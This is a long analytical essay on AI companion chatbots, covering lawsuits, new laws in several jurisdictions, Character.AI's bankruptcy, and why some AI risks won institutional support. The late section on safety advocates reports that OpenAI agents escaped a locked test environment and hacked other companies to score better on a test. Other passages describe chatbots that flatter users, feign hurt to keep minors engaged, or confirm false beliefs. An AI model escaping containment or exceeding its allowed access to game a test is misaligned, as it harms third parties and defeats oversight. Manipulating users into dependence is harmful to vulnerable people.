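| Complaints about flattery, April 2025 | OpenAI began to withdraw the update | Three days |
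| Protests at the loss of GPT-4o, August 2025 | OpenAI restored it for paying users | Days |
| The Raines' lawsuit, August 2025 | OpenAI released parental controls | About five weeks |
| FTC inquiry, Senate hearing and California's law, September and October 2025 | Character.AI ended open-ended chat for minors | Two to seven weeks |

The order of events does not prove what caused them. A company cannot rewrite its model for minors in a day, so Character.AI must have started before Garcia sued, perhaps because it knew that a lawsuit was coming. The table also leaves out lawsuits that changed nothing. But pressure from users and their lawyers explains most of the changes, and OpenAI acted fastest when its customers were angry. Two of the changes restored what users were attached to, although Replika's users waited weeks.

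In October 2026 Tech Justice Law (2026), which also represented Garcia, announced three more lawsuits against OpenAI, one over the death of a 15-year-old. CBS News' *She confided in ChatGPT the night of her suicide* reports on a mother who blames ChatGPT's design for her daughter's death.

### What the new laws require

New York's law on AI companions took effect on 5 November 2025. Companies must tell users at the start of a conversation, and every three hours if it continues, that they are not communicating with a human. They must also have a procedure for recognising when someone expresses suicidal thoughts and referring them to a crisis service. The state's attorney general can seek up to $15,000 for each day a company breaks the law.

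California's SB 243, which took effect in January 2026, began as a more ambitious bill. An earlier version would have required operators to take reasonable steps to stop chatbots from giving out rewards at unpredictable intervals or encouraging "increased engagement, usage, or response rates" (California Senate Judiciary Committee, *Companion chatbots*, 2025). The California branch of the American Academy of Pediatrics supported the bill and singled out this clause, which was close to what critics of engagement metrics had asked for. The clause was still in the bill when the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection analysed it for a hearing on 8 July (*Companion chatbots*, 2025).

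By September the clause had been removed. The version summarised in the California Legislature's *SB 243* (2025) required companies to disclose that a chatbot was artificial only if a reasonable person would otherwise be misled or if they knew the user was a minor. According to the California Legislature's *Companion chatbots* (2025), the state Senate had passed the earlier version by 28 votes to 5, and the Assembly passed the later one by 59 to 1.

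Industry groups had opposed the bill, but the deleted clause was also too vague for companies to know what they were allowed to build, because even a good joke or a correct answer encourages engagement. A rule against specific tactics would have been easier to follow and enforce. Washington State passed one for minors in 2026 that bans companion chatbots from tactics such as acting hurt when a child tries to leave, which researchers had found in popular apps a few months earlier.

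In California, a duty to deal with suicidal users survived, along with rules for minors. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Companion chatbots* (2026), companies must remind minors that the chatbot is AI and that they should take breaks, and must prevent it from producing sexually explicit material. People can sue for at least $1,000 for each violation that injures them. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter bill, AB 1064, saying it might keep children from using chatbots altogether. Legislators have since proposed further rules, including pausing conversations when a user is in crisis.

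Illinois came closest to meeting Weizenbaum's 1976 demand. In August 2025 it barred anyone from offering therapy through AI, with fines of up to $10,000, but let licensed therapists use it for paperwork. The state's association of social workers had campaigned for the law. Barry Gordon had found in 1965 that programmers lacked this kind of rule from a professional body, but the body behind the Illinois law represented therapists. Therapists also had an interest in keeping out a cheaper competitor, and the law may deny some patients a program like Therabot that could have helped them. Companion chatbots that never call themselves therapists can still comfort people in Illinois.

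China has written the broadest rules. Its internet regulator published a draft on human-like AI services in December 2025, and a final version followed in 2026. Under the draft, companies could not make it a design goal to replace social contact or induce dependence, and their services could not impersonate an elderly user's relatives. The draft also required companies to remind people to stop after two hours of continuous use, end a conversation promptly when a user asked to leave, and have a staff member take over if someone spoke of suicide.

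Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has prohibited AI systems that manipulate people or exploit their age or disability, where this is likely to cause significant harm. Since August 2026, it has also required companies to make sure that people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. The prohibition could in principle apply to a manipulative companion, but the average effects that researchers have measured are small, so a regulator would probably have to build a case around individual victims.

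| What critics asked designers to do | Where it is now law |
|---|---|
| Keep machines out of certain human roles | Illinois, for therapy |
| Give programs no persona and no "I" | Nowhere |
| Disclose that the user is talking to a machine | New York, California, Washington State, China and the EU |
| Show how the system works and where its understanding ends | Nowhere |
| Do not optimise for attachment | China; Washington State, for some tactics used on minors |
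| Do not replace human care | China and Illinois, in part |

Disclosure has spread furthest, although it does little to prevent attachment. It is cheap, and an official can check it by opening the app.

Nearly all these laws include a duty to respond to suicidal users, which was not among the critics' main requests. They wrote about ordinary people who confide in machines, and paid little attention to what a machine should do when a user says he wants to die.

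### Where plaintiffs and legislators found their arguments

Garcia's lawyers named the ELIZA effect in their complaint and accused Character.AI of exploiting it. They cited recent authors, Claypool and the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, but none of Weizenbaum's own work. Tech Policy Press' *Breaking Down the Lawsuit Against Character.AI Over Teen's Suicide* does mention him. Judge Conway's summary of the facts also quotes a 2021 paper by Emily Bender and colleagues, who warned that people read meaning into any text in a language they speak.

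The lawyers made better use of Google's 2022 paper on its chatbot LaMDA, which Shazeer and De Freitas had co-written. In it, they and their colleagues acknowledged that people extend social expectations to human-like programs even when they know the programs are not human, and that people confide in a program that confides in them. Youngme Moon had demonstrated the second effect in the 1990s, and designers had used it ever since. In court, the lawyers cited the same finding as evidence that the founders knew what their product would do.

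California's legislators mostly did not draw on the early critiques. The Senate committee built its case on Setzer's death, the Texas family's story, an essay in *MIT Technology Review* and OpenAI's system card, from which it quoted the passage about users bonding with the model. The Assembly committee cited Weizenbaum's 1966 paper, but only in a short history of chatbots. It introduced him as the inventor of the first chatbot, wrote that ELIZA often got stuck in loops, and moved on to the kinds of chatbot that businesses use, without mentioning his regrets.

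Witnesses before Congress were also new to the dispute. *US Senate Hearing On 'Examining the Harm of AI Chatbots'* (Lima-Strong, 2025) lists the five who testified on 16 September 2025. Three were parents, including Garcia and Matthew Raine, and the others came from the American Psychological Association and Common Sense Media, which advises parents about technology. Legal scholars described the problem in different terms. In *Written Testimony of Gaia Bernstein*, Bernstein (2026) told the Maryland Senate that companion bots were a public health problem. Public Citizen's *Counterfeit Companionship* (2026) gave legislators a model state law.

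The older critics gave the lawyers little more than a name for the effect. OpenAI's system card probably helped California's bill more than *Computer Power and Human Reason*, because a committee could quote the company's own admission of the risk.

### Privacy, and adults who lose a companion

Laws that protect minors require companies to find out who is a minor. Companies can ask everyone for identification or infer people's ages from how they talk, and either way adults give up some privacy. Companies also have to scan intimate conversations to detect suicidal users. In *AI Chatbots* (2026), the Virginia legislature's technology commission, JCOTS, favors privacy-respecting defaults and rules about design features over rules about content. This is sensible advice, but a company that knows nothing about its users still cannot treat a 14-year-old differently from an adult.

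Companion companies already held much private information about their users before any law required age checks. Garcia (2025) told senators that the chatbots' memory captured "a psychiatric profile of our kids". A photograph of an identity card, taken for an age check, seems to add little to this information, but it can link an anonymous confession to a name.

China's draft also illustrates the worry about free speech. It would stop companies from cultivating dependence, but it would also ban chatbots from producing content that endangers national security, which in China can include criticism of the government. Government Technology reports that EFF thought even California's bill could amount to regulating a company's speech. A reminder every three hours is a very mild form of such regulation, but a government with the power to decide how a companion may express affection could restrict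 speech much more.

These changes most directly hurt adults who lose a companion. When Replika's characters turned cold in February 2023, moderators of its largest user forum posted the numbers of suicide prevention services. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, people wrote that they had lost a friend, and the company brought the old model back for subscribers within days. It retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, and some users protested again. 404 Media's *Lobotomized Character.ai Is Showing What AI Enshittification Looks Like* describes adults who disliked new filters, age checks and a replacement model that one found "lobotomized".

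Grief of this kind supports the critics' point about attachment, but the person grieving did nothing wrong, and someone who has relied on a companion for two years may have little else to turn to when they lose it. A regulator or company can soften the loss with notice, a gradual reduction in access and a copy of the conversations. Character.AI gave teenagers less than four weeks' notice.

Users' grief also counts against John McCarthy's advice to wait until a technology exists before arguing about it. In 1976, nobody would have mourned a therapist program that was never built. By 2023, restricting a companion meant taking something away from people who loved it, and they protested harder than any critic. Waiting had made the harms and benefits clearer, as McCarthy hoped, but it had also made restrictions more painful to impose.

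### Character.AI's bankruptcy

Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. In *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), the company blamed "significant legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds". CNN's *Character.ai files for bankruptcy following lawsuits alleging ties to teen suicides* (2026) and CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* both discussed the filing in the context of the families' lawsuits.

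Lawsuits were probably not the main cause of Character.AI's bankruptcy. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) relays 404 Media's reading of a declaration by the chief executive. According to the declaration, the company spent $13.8 million a month on computing in 2024 and $10 million a month in 2025, while its total revenue never exceeded $5.3 million a month. In the first eight months of 2026 it spent $56.1 million on computing, or about $7 million a month, and another $19.7 million on salaries. It would have been losing money quickly even without legal costs. The company did say that legal costs contributed, and it must have lost some customers when it ended open-ended chat for minors.

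These figures also complicate the idea that users' attachment is profitable. Character.AI had millions of devoted users but earned too little from them to cover its computing costs. Investors, who had valued the company at $1 billion in 2023, covered the difference for as long as they expected attachment to become profitable. Larger companies can run companions at a loss for much longer.

Apart from the brand and the software, the most valuable assets left to sell were the users and their conversations. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data*, reports that the first bidder for the app was Smirks and Pangs Acquisition, a newly formed company, and that Character.AI tried to keep the bidder's backer, Octave Advisors, secret until the judge made it reveal the name. State attorneys general counted 2.1 million minors among the more than 21 million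 American accounts, and 42 attorneys general moved to block the sale. Rijo (2026), in *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions*, found that the standard contract for bidders contained none of the nine conditions set by 39 states and the District of Columbia.

Character.ai announced on 2 December, in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), that Smirks and Pangs had won with a bid of over $32 million and that Disney would pay $20 million to license some of Character.ai's technology. Adults would keep their accounts, characters and chat histories under the new owner. The sale would exclude accounts belonging to anyone under 18. A Delaware court will consider the terms on 7 and 8 December, and if it approves them, the new owner will take over the companions around the end of the year.

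## Which AI risks won institutional support, 2010 to 2026

The state attorneys general who tried to block the sale of Character.AI objected to the transfer of children's data, and officials in Italy and Germany had also used privacy rules to act against companion products. Until very recently, hardly any agency had the job of dealing with users' attachment to these products.

Three other worries won staff, money and rules long before attachment to computers did, or on a much larger scale. They are privacy; biased decisions, such as hiring software that favours men; and catastrophe, meaning that people use AI to kill on a large scale or lose control of it.

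### Privacy

The American lawyer Alan Westin warned about computerised files in his 1967 book *Privacy and Freedom*. The German state of Hesse passed the first data protection law in 1970. Willis Ware, a computer scientist at RAND, chaired a US government committee on the subject. In 1973 the committee proposed that nobody should keep secret files on people, and that people should be able to see and correct their records. Congress passed a Privacy Act for federal agencies the next year.

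Engineers got a precise measure of privacy much later, in 2006, when Cynthia Dwork and her colleagues defined differential privacy. The definition applies to software that adds random noise to the statistics it publishes. Software that publishes statistics from a hospital's records is differentially private if every possible result is almost equally likely with or without any one patient's record. The two probabilities may differ by at most a factor of e^ε, where the designer chooses ε. If ε is 0.1, the factor is about 1.105, so the published figures reveal very little about whether that patient was in the records. The US Census Bureau used the method for the 2020 census.

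The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, which took effect in 2018, lets regulators fine a company up to 4 per cent of its worldwide turnover and requires many organisations to appoint a data protection officer. Ireland's regulator fined Meta €1.2 billion in 2023. A study for the California government estimated that companies would at first spend up to $55 billion complying with the state's own privacy law. Advertising companies could pay these large sums and go on selling targeted advertisements.

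### Biased decisions

In the 1980s St George's Hospital Medical School in London used a program to choose which applicants to interview. It was written to imitate the school's past selectors, so it marked down women and people with foreign-sounding names. In 1988 the Commission for Racial Equality found that the program might have denied interviews to as many as 60 applicants a year. The Commission could rely on Britain's existing law against racial discrimination in education, so it did not need a theory of computer ethics.

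Under US federal guidelines from 1978, officials generally suspect discrimination if an employer selects one group at less than four fifths of the rate for the most successful group. An employer who hires 30 of 100 male applicants and 20 of 100 female applicants has a ratio of 0.67 and would have to explain it. The calculation is the same whether a manager or a program made the choice.

In 2018, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru compared how accurately three companies' face analysis programs identified the sex of people with different skin tones. The programs were wrong up to 34.7 per cent of the time for darker-skinned women and at most 0.8 per cent of the time for lighter-skinned men. When Buolamwini and Deborah Raji retested the three companies' programs later that year, all three had released new versions with much smaller gaps. In 2019, the US National Science Foundation and Amazon promised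 $10 million each for research on fairness in AI. Amazon's prize for chatbots that people would talk to for 20 minutes was then in its third year.

The rules on bias are often weak in practice. Since 2023 New York City has required employers who use automated hiring tools to publish an independent audit each year, with fines starting at $500. When researchers checked the websites of 391 employers, they found audits on 18.

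### Catastrophe

Norbert Wiener warned in 1960 that a machine might pursue the purpose its makers gave it even if that was not what they really wanted. The warning had little institutional support for fifty years. In 2014 the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* brought it to a wider public, and in January 2015 Elon Musk gave $10 million for research to the Future of Life Institute, a charity concerned with extreme risks.

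Funding arrived before anyone had a good way to measure the problem. In 2016 Dario Amodei, then at Google and now chief executive of Anthropic, helped to write "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", which restated the problem as engineering tasks. In one example, a cleaning robot rewarded whenever it sees no mess might switch off its own cameras. From about 2022, researchers began to test whether models had specific dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computers or helping a novice make a pathogen. In 2023 the British government put £100 million into the body that became the UK AI Security Institute.

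Laws followed, with the EU's AI Act setting duties for the makers of the most capable models since August 2025 and California's SB 53 taking effect in January 2026. A draft bill in Congress would give the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation $100 million a year, according to Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far*. Firms have also lost sales. Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that Anthropic had to suspend two models for several weeks in 2026 to comply with export controls, and that OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 and restrict access to it.

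### The four compared

| | Privacy | Biased decisions | Catastrophe | Attachment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early warning | Alan Westin, 1967 | Commission for Racial Equality, 1988 | Norbert Wiener, 1960 | Joseph Weizenbaum, 1966 to 1976 |
| First law that applied | Hesse, 1970 | US Civil Rights Act, 1964 | EU AI Act, 2025 | New York, 2025 |
| Usable measure | Differential privacy, 2006 | Four-fifths rule, 1978 | Tests for dangerous abilities, about 2022 | Chatbots of graded warmth, 2025 |
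| Who paid for research | Governments and companies holding data | The US science agency, Amazon | Private donors, then governments and AI companies | Companies that wanted more attachment; recently OpenAI and British government researchers |
| Cost to firms | Lawyers, compliance staff, large fines | Audits and retraining models | Testing, security, delayed releases | Reminders and age checks, or losing what customers pay for |

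Discrimination law is older than the software it now covers, and privacy law is older than almost all the software it covers. Campaigners on both subjects could therefore start by showing that a program broke an existing rule, but Weizenbaum had no such rule to cite when he criticized computer companionship.

A shortage of measurements does not fully explain why attachment fell behind in winning support. Reeves and Nass had run an experiment on politeness to computers by the mid-1990s, and Bickmore and Picard were measuring users' bonds with a program by 2005. When Musk gave his $10 million, the evidence about loss of control was mostly arguments, but the donors thought those arguments important enough to pay for evidence. Companies that paid for research on attachment, such as Microsoft and Amazon, mostly wanted to know how to hold users' attention.

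The last row of the table probably matters more. An employer can still sell its products after auditing its hiring software, and a company whose model refuses to help make weapons loses almost no customers. A companion company that stopped encouraging attachment would give up much of what its subscribers pay for. Even campaigners against catastrophe have had the most success with requests that cost companies little. Many companies publish safety policies and test for knowledge of weapons, but they have slowed the training of new models only briefly and by their own choice.

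### What the safety frameworks cover

OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, tracked four dangers: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, models acting autonomously, and persuasion. The GPT-4o system card of August 2024 rated persuasion as the model's only medium risk and described emotional reliance in a separate section. In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework. Fortune (2025) reported that critics objected, and that Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, accused the company of quietly reducing its commitments.

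OpenAI left persuasion out of the second version of its *Preparedness Framework* because, it wrote, persuasion did not fit the framework's definition of severe harm and many of the problems needed solutions from society as a whole. It said it would keep studying models' "persuasive and relational capabilities" elsewhere. The blogger thezvi quotes the passage in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*. The framework defines severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. To qualify, a danger must also be plausible, measurable and new, and the harm must be either sudden or impossible to put right.

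Attachment was never likely to meet criteria that required a risk to be new and fast-acting as well as large in scale. It might injure thousands of people if enough use the product, but it develops over months and is not new, since ELIZA's users were confiding in a program in the 1960s. The criteria are sensible for identifying a model that could help someone start an epidemic, but they exclude any harm that grows slowly, however many people it affects.

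OpenAI instead added emotional reliance to its ordinary safety tests. According to its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card*, another language model grades ChatGPT's replies on whether they follow the company's rules on unhealthy dependence. This is a gain for the critics, because someone at OpenAI now has to look at the score. But the test grades only what the model writes, so it cannot show whether users are becoming dependent. A poor score also has a less definite consequence than a "critical" rating under the framework. Nolan notes that OpenAI has pledged to pause development at that rating until it has better controls.

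Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its framework in 2025, but focused on large shifts in belief and behaviour in high-stakes settings. Anthropic's policy has focused on weapons and on AI that automates research. None of the three companies' frameworks treats emotional reliance as a danger that could stop a release.

The EU's code of practice, which companies can sign to show that they comply with the AI Act, comes closer. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, companies must always assess four risks, including harmful manipulation. The code's safety chapter, in *AI Act Documents*, defines this as distorting people's behaviour or beliefs by targeting large populations or important decision-makers. It mentions long conversations in which people cannot detect the influence, which sounds very like talking to a companion chatbot, but it does not mention emotional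 reliance.

Companies that sign the code must also look for other risks, and its examples include "public mental health". However, a risk counts only if it is specific to the abilities of the most advanced models. Most attachment does not meet that condition. Kirk and colleagues produced it with a model that anyone can download. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026), a study of 695 reported incidents, classed 54 as unhealthy dependence and found that emotional dependence does not require the AI to act autonomously, because "repeated conversation is enough to produce it". Reported incidents mostly reflect what journalists and courts notice, so this share does not show how common the problem is.

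The code does cover the worst outcomes, since it requires a company to report a death within ten days of learning that its model led to it, even indirectly, and serious harm to someone's mental health within fifteen. If companies comply, the European authorities will gradually build a record of rare disasters that trials with a thousand people are too small to provide.

Governments commissioned the *International AI Safety Report* after a summit at Bletchley Park in 2023, and more than 100 experts contributed to the second edition. That edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), discusses emotional dependence under "risks to human autonomy", separately from manipulation, and includes a box on AI companions. Yoshua Bengio, who led the work, said that the use of companions and attachment to them had "spread like wildfire", according to the Irish Examiner's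 *Seven takeaways from the latest artificial intelligence safety report*. The editors narrowed this edition to emerging risks and so left out bias and privacy, which the previous edition had covered and which were better established as concerns than attachment.

Bengio and colleagues offer little advice on what to do about attachment. They make no policy recommendations, and the remedies they discuss, such as teaching people about AI and testing whether employees rely on it too much, address errors of judgement. They call for access to companies' data and for longer studies. They describe an "evidence dilemma", in which early action can entrench bad rules and delay can leave people unprotected. McCarthy and Weizenbaum each argued one side of this dilemma in 1976.

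### How a worry travels inside a company

Most of these documents are voluntary, so their effect depends on the people who work under them. In 2018 Andrew McNamara, Justin Smith and Emerson Murphy-Hill tested whether a code of ethics changes what software developers decide. They gave 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers eleven short stories about ethical problems at work. Some participants first received the code of the Association for Computing Machinery, the main professional society for computing, and were told to consider it. Their answers did not differ detectably from those of the other participants.

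Participants in the experiment briefly read a code and answered questions about imaginary cases, so it provides little evidence about a code that an employer enforces every day. But it is consistent with what happened to the British robotics principles of 2010, which nobody had to follow. It also supports what Barry Gordon said in 1965 about programmers lacking a professional body behind them. The computing society can expel a member but cannot stop anyone from writing software.

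Companies have also hired people to raise ethical concerns full time. In 2023 Sanna Ali and her colleagues published interviews with 25 people who had done this work in technology companies. The interviewees described three obstacles. Teams organised their work around launching products, and ethics got in the way. Managers rewarded progress on numerical targets, and ethical problems were hard to put into numbers. Frequent reorganisations broke up the relationships that ethics staff relied on to get things done. The interviewees also felt that raising a problem put their careers at risk.

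Someone worried about users' attachment would have met all three obstacles, especially the second. The company already measured attachment as engagement and wanted it to rise. A colleague worried about bias could at least show a manager two error rates and ask why they differed.

Engineers have similar difficulties. Also in 2023, David Widder and colleagues reported on a survey of 115 software engineers and interviews with 21. The engineers' worries ranged from simple bugs to whether their industry should exist. Many knew what was wrong but could not change it, because they feared for their jobs or visas, or because their company's incentives discouraged it. Widder and colleagues concluded that teaching engineers to recognise ethical problems would not be enough unless they also had more power to act on them.

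Timnit Gebru had more standing than most critics. She co-led Google's ethical AI team until December 2020, when she left in a dispute over a paper on large language models by Emily Bender and colleagues. She says the company fired her. Judge Conway later quoted the paper in the case against Character.AI.

University research does reach companies. Hancheng Cao and colleagues found about 70,000 citations of HCI research in American patents over thirty years. Patents cited 20.1 per cent of the papers from the field's leading conferences, compared with 9.7 per cent for leading journals and conferences across science. The figure was between 60 and 80 per cent at one conference, where researchers mainly present new interface techniques. On average, patents came 10.5 years after the papers they cited. A typical patent citing Bickmore and Picard's 2005 paper would therefore date from about 2015,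 two years before Replika came out.

This evidence counts against the idea that companies ignored the critics because they did not read HCI research. Inventors read the field selectively, looking for things to make, as Philip Agre had found AI researchers did. Patent citations therefore measure the success of techniques and would miss a warning even if a company had acted on it. For example, a company that decided against giving its assistant a face would not have filed a patent about that decision.

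### The signers of the pause letter

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking laboratories to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed. For *Why They're Worried* (2023), Struckman and Kupiec emailed 143 early signers to ask why they had signed, received 37 replies and interviewed 21 people.

Few of these signers expected a pause, and most did not share the fear of an apocalypse expressed in the letter. They signed because they wanted developers to slow down, regulators to act, or the public to pay attention. The computer scientist Moshe Vardi signed even though he "disagreed with almost every line". The sample is small, and people with more complicated reasons may have been more likely to answer.

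Several of them named people's attachment to chatbots, which the letter had not mentioned, and Struckman and Kupiec traced the worry back to ELIZA. Alessandro Perilli, a former technology executive, said people had not changed since ELIZA but AI had become more powerful. Camilo Rojas, who worked on "empathetic technology" in Pattie Maes's group at MIT, thought it was unnecessary to give AI human-like qualities. He worried about products that presented ChatGPT as a coach, because people form strong bonds with coaches. Ricardo Baeza-Yates mentioned a man in Belgium who had killed himself after talking to a chatbot.

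Another signer was Benjamin Kuipers, by then a professor at the University of Michigan, who in 1976 had complained about the harsh tone of Weizenbaum's book. In 2023 he said that the companies were "not actively interested in destroying the world", but that none trusted the others to stop.

The interviews suggest that the two campaigns have never been entirely separate. People who worried about attachment signed a letter about extreme risks because it was the one getting attention. This probably didn't help them, since the press mostly discussed the pause and the apocalypse.

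### Safety advocates in 2026

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked into at least two other companies to score better on a cybersecurity test. Sam Altman said the incident had affected him "viscerally" and forced OpenAI to pause training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). A week later employees of the leading companies published "Pacing the Frontier". Nolan counted more than 1,200 signers, including Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta.

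The signers asked the US government to support an international effort to develop "the technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI research, but did not ask any company to slow down. They were especially concerned about AI systems that design their own successors faster than people can understand them. In a reply quoted in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, OpenAI agreed that the world might one day need to pace AI and offered to help.

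The letter has public support that Weizenbaum lacked, since his sympathisers mostly kept quiet in public. But its signers ask for less than he did. They want to develop ways to slow or stop AI now and decide later whether to use them. This resembles McCarthy's advice to wait until the technology exists, though he did not propose preparing in advance.

Fortune (2026) reported that Jacob Coxon, who had done research at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic in September because he thought the two companies cared more about beating each other than about safety.

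On 18 November, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, published a much more hostile document that it had organised, *The MisAnthropic Statement*. Its signers write that Anthropic warns about self-improving AI "yet races to build it first", and that it is "not a safe AI company". Constantin (2026), in *‘Not a safe AI company’: MisAnthropic Statement targets Anthropic*, reports the organisers' three charges, which are that Anthropic presents self-improving AI to investors as an advantage, that in February it dropped its commitments to pause unilaterally, and that it lobbied to weaken safety bills. The signers include people who want to stop the race and people who want to speed it up.

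Nolan's account of why employees want governments involved includes a reply to the second charge. A company that stops alone may hand the lead to a less careful rival. That argument has some force, but any company and its rivals can all use it at any time.

In effect, the Center for AI Safety is accusing Anthropic of turning a warning about catastrophe into a brand. Evidence from the industry as a whole is mixed, since several companies test and restrict their models, but some have also withdrawn promises. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) describes how companies that once broadly prohibited military work now seek it.

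Some of the companion critics signed the statement too, including Tristan Harris and Meetali Jain, who leads Tech Justice Law. Douglas Hofstadter, who wrote about the ELIZA effect in 1995, also signed. The statement covers self-improving AI, safety pledges and lobbying, and does not mention attachment.

Safety advocates have far more allies inside the companies than companion critics do. Safety advocates can also cite tests of what models can do and, since July 2026, a break-in that the company responsible disclosed. Companion critics have had good experiments only since 2025, and the companies hold most of the remaining evidence.

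Critics of AI companions have firmer legal footing than critics concerned about loss of control. American state legislators introduced about 100 chatbot bills in 2026, and 16 became law, according to the Virginia Division of Legislative Services' *2026 AI Chatbots Report* (2026). Bereaved families brought the courts cases with an identifiable victim and product. In the view of Axios (2026), lawsuits claiming that chatbots had inspired violence were moving the fight over AI safety into the courts by March 2026. The first lawsuits over loss of control came later that year, judging by the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter* (2026).

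A real slowdown would cost an AI company more than a companion rule could, but a reputation for caution can be worth money. Fortune (2026) reported in August that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, accuses Amodei of "regulatory capture", meaning that Anthropic stirs up fear to win strict rules that only it could easily follow. The share sale shows how much investors were willing to pay for a company with this reputation. The Chinese news report *全球史上最大IPO今晚敲钟！诺奖图灵奖得主联名反对* (凤凰网, 2026) says that Anthropic raised $81.3 billion at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, with orders for nearly seven times the shares on offer. Anthropic set the price on the day the statement came out, when investors had probably already placed their orders, so the sale does not show whether the accusation would have put them off. They were also buying fast-growing revenue, and it is unclear how much the reputation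 added.

No company has raised a comparable sum by promising a companion that users would be less likely to love. Safety advocates also have money for politics. Amodei gave $1 million to a fund that supports candidates who favour AI safety, according to Transformer's *Kimi K3 is no reason for China panic*.

### Whether the harms are comparable

One objection is that this comparison is misleading because the harms are too different. If AI had even a one in a thousand chance of killing everyone, the expected loss would be about eight million lives. Attachment to computer companions makes many people feel better and a minority worse, and most of them can stop. On this view, anyone who accepts those figures should give more money to preventing catastrophe, and this is enough to explain the difference in funding.

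This is a good argument about how to rank attachment and catastrophe, but it does not explain why privacy and fairness won support. A leaked address or an unfair rejection also does limited harm to one person, yet laws have covered both for decades. Severity therefore cannot be the only reason some risks got staff and rules.

Consent better explains which risks won support. Adults choose to download a companion and may love it, whereas job applicants don't choose the software that rejects them and nobody agrees to an epidemic. Outsiders are therefore slow to interfere with companions, often rightly. If consent is the reason, they should interfere first where it counts for less, and legislators have indeed concentrated on children. Regulators also find it easier to set targets for privacy and bias, such as no leaks and equal error rates. Very few people would want to prevent all fondness for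 machines, so someone has to decide how much is too much.

Rainer Rehak of the Weizenbaum Institute in Berlin argues in *AI Narrative Breakdown* (2025) that utopian and apocalyptic stories about AI hide acute problems, and that treating AI systems as agents distracts from the organisations that build and use them. If he is right, worries about catastrophe may have drawn some attention away from the risk of users becoming attached to these systems.

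There is some evidence against this. The UK AI Security Institute, which governments support mainly because of extreme risks, helped with the best experiment on attachment so far, and the safety report that left out bias and privacy kept a section on companions. Work on attachment seems to have gained more than it lost from the money spent on catastrophic risks.

The two subjects also overlap. Bengio and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers trained language models to sound warmer and more empathetic. The warmer models were 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as confirming false beliefs, promoting conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice. They scored about as well as the originals on standard benchmarks, so a safety team that relied on those benchmarks would have missed the change.
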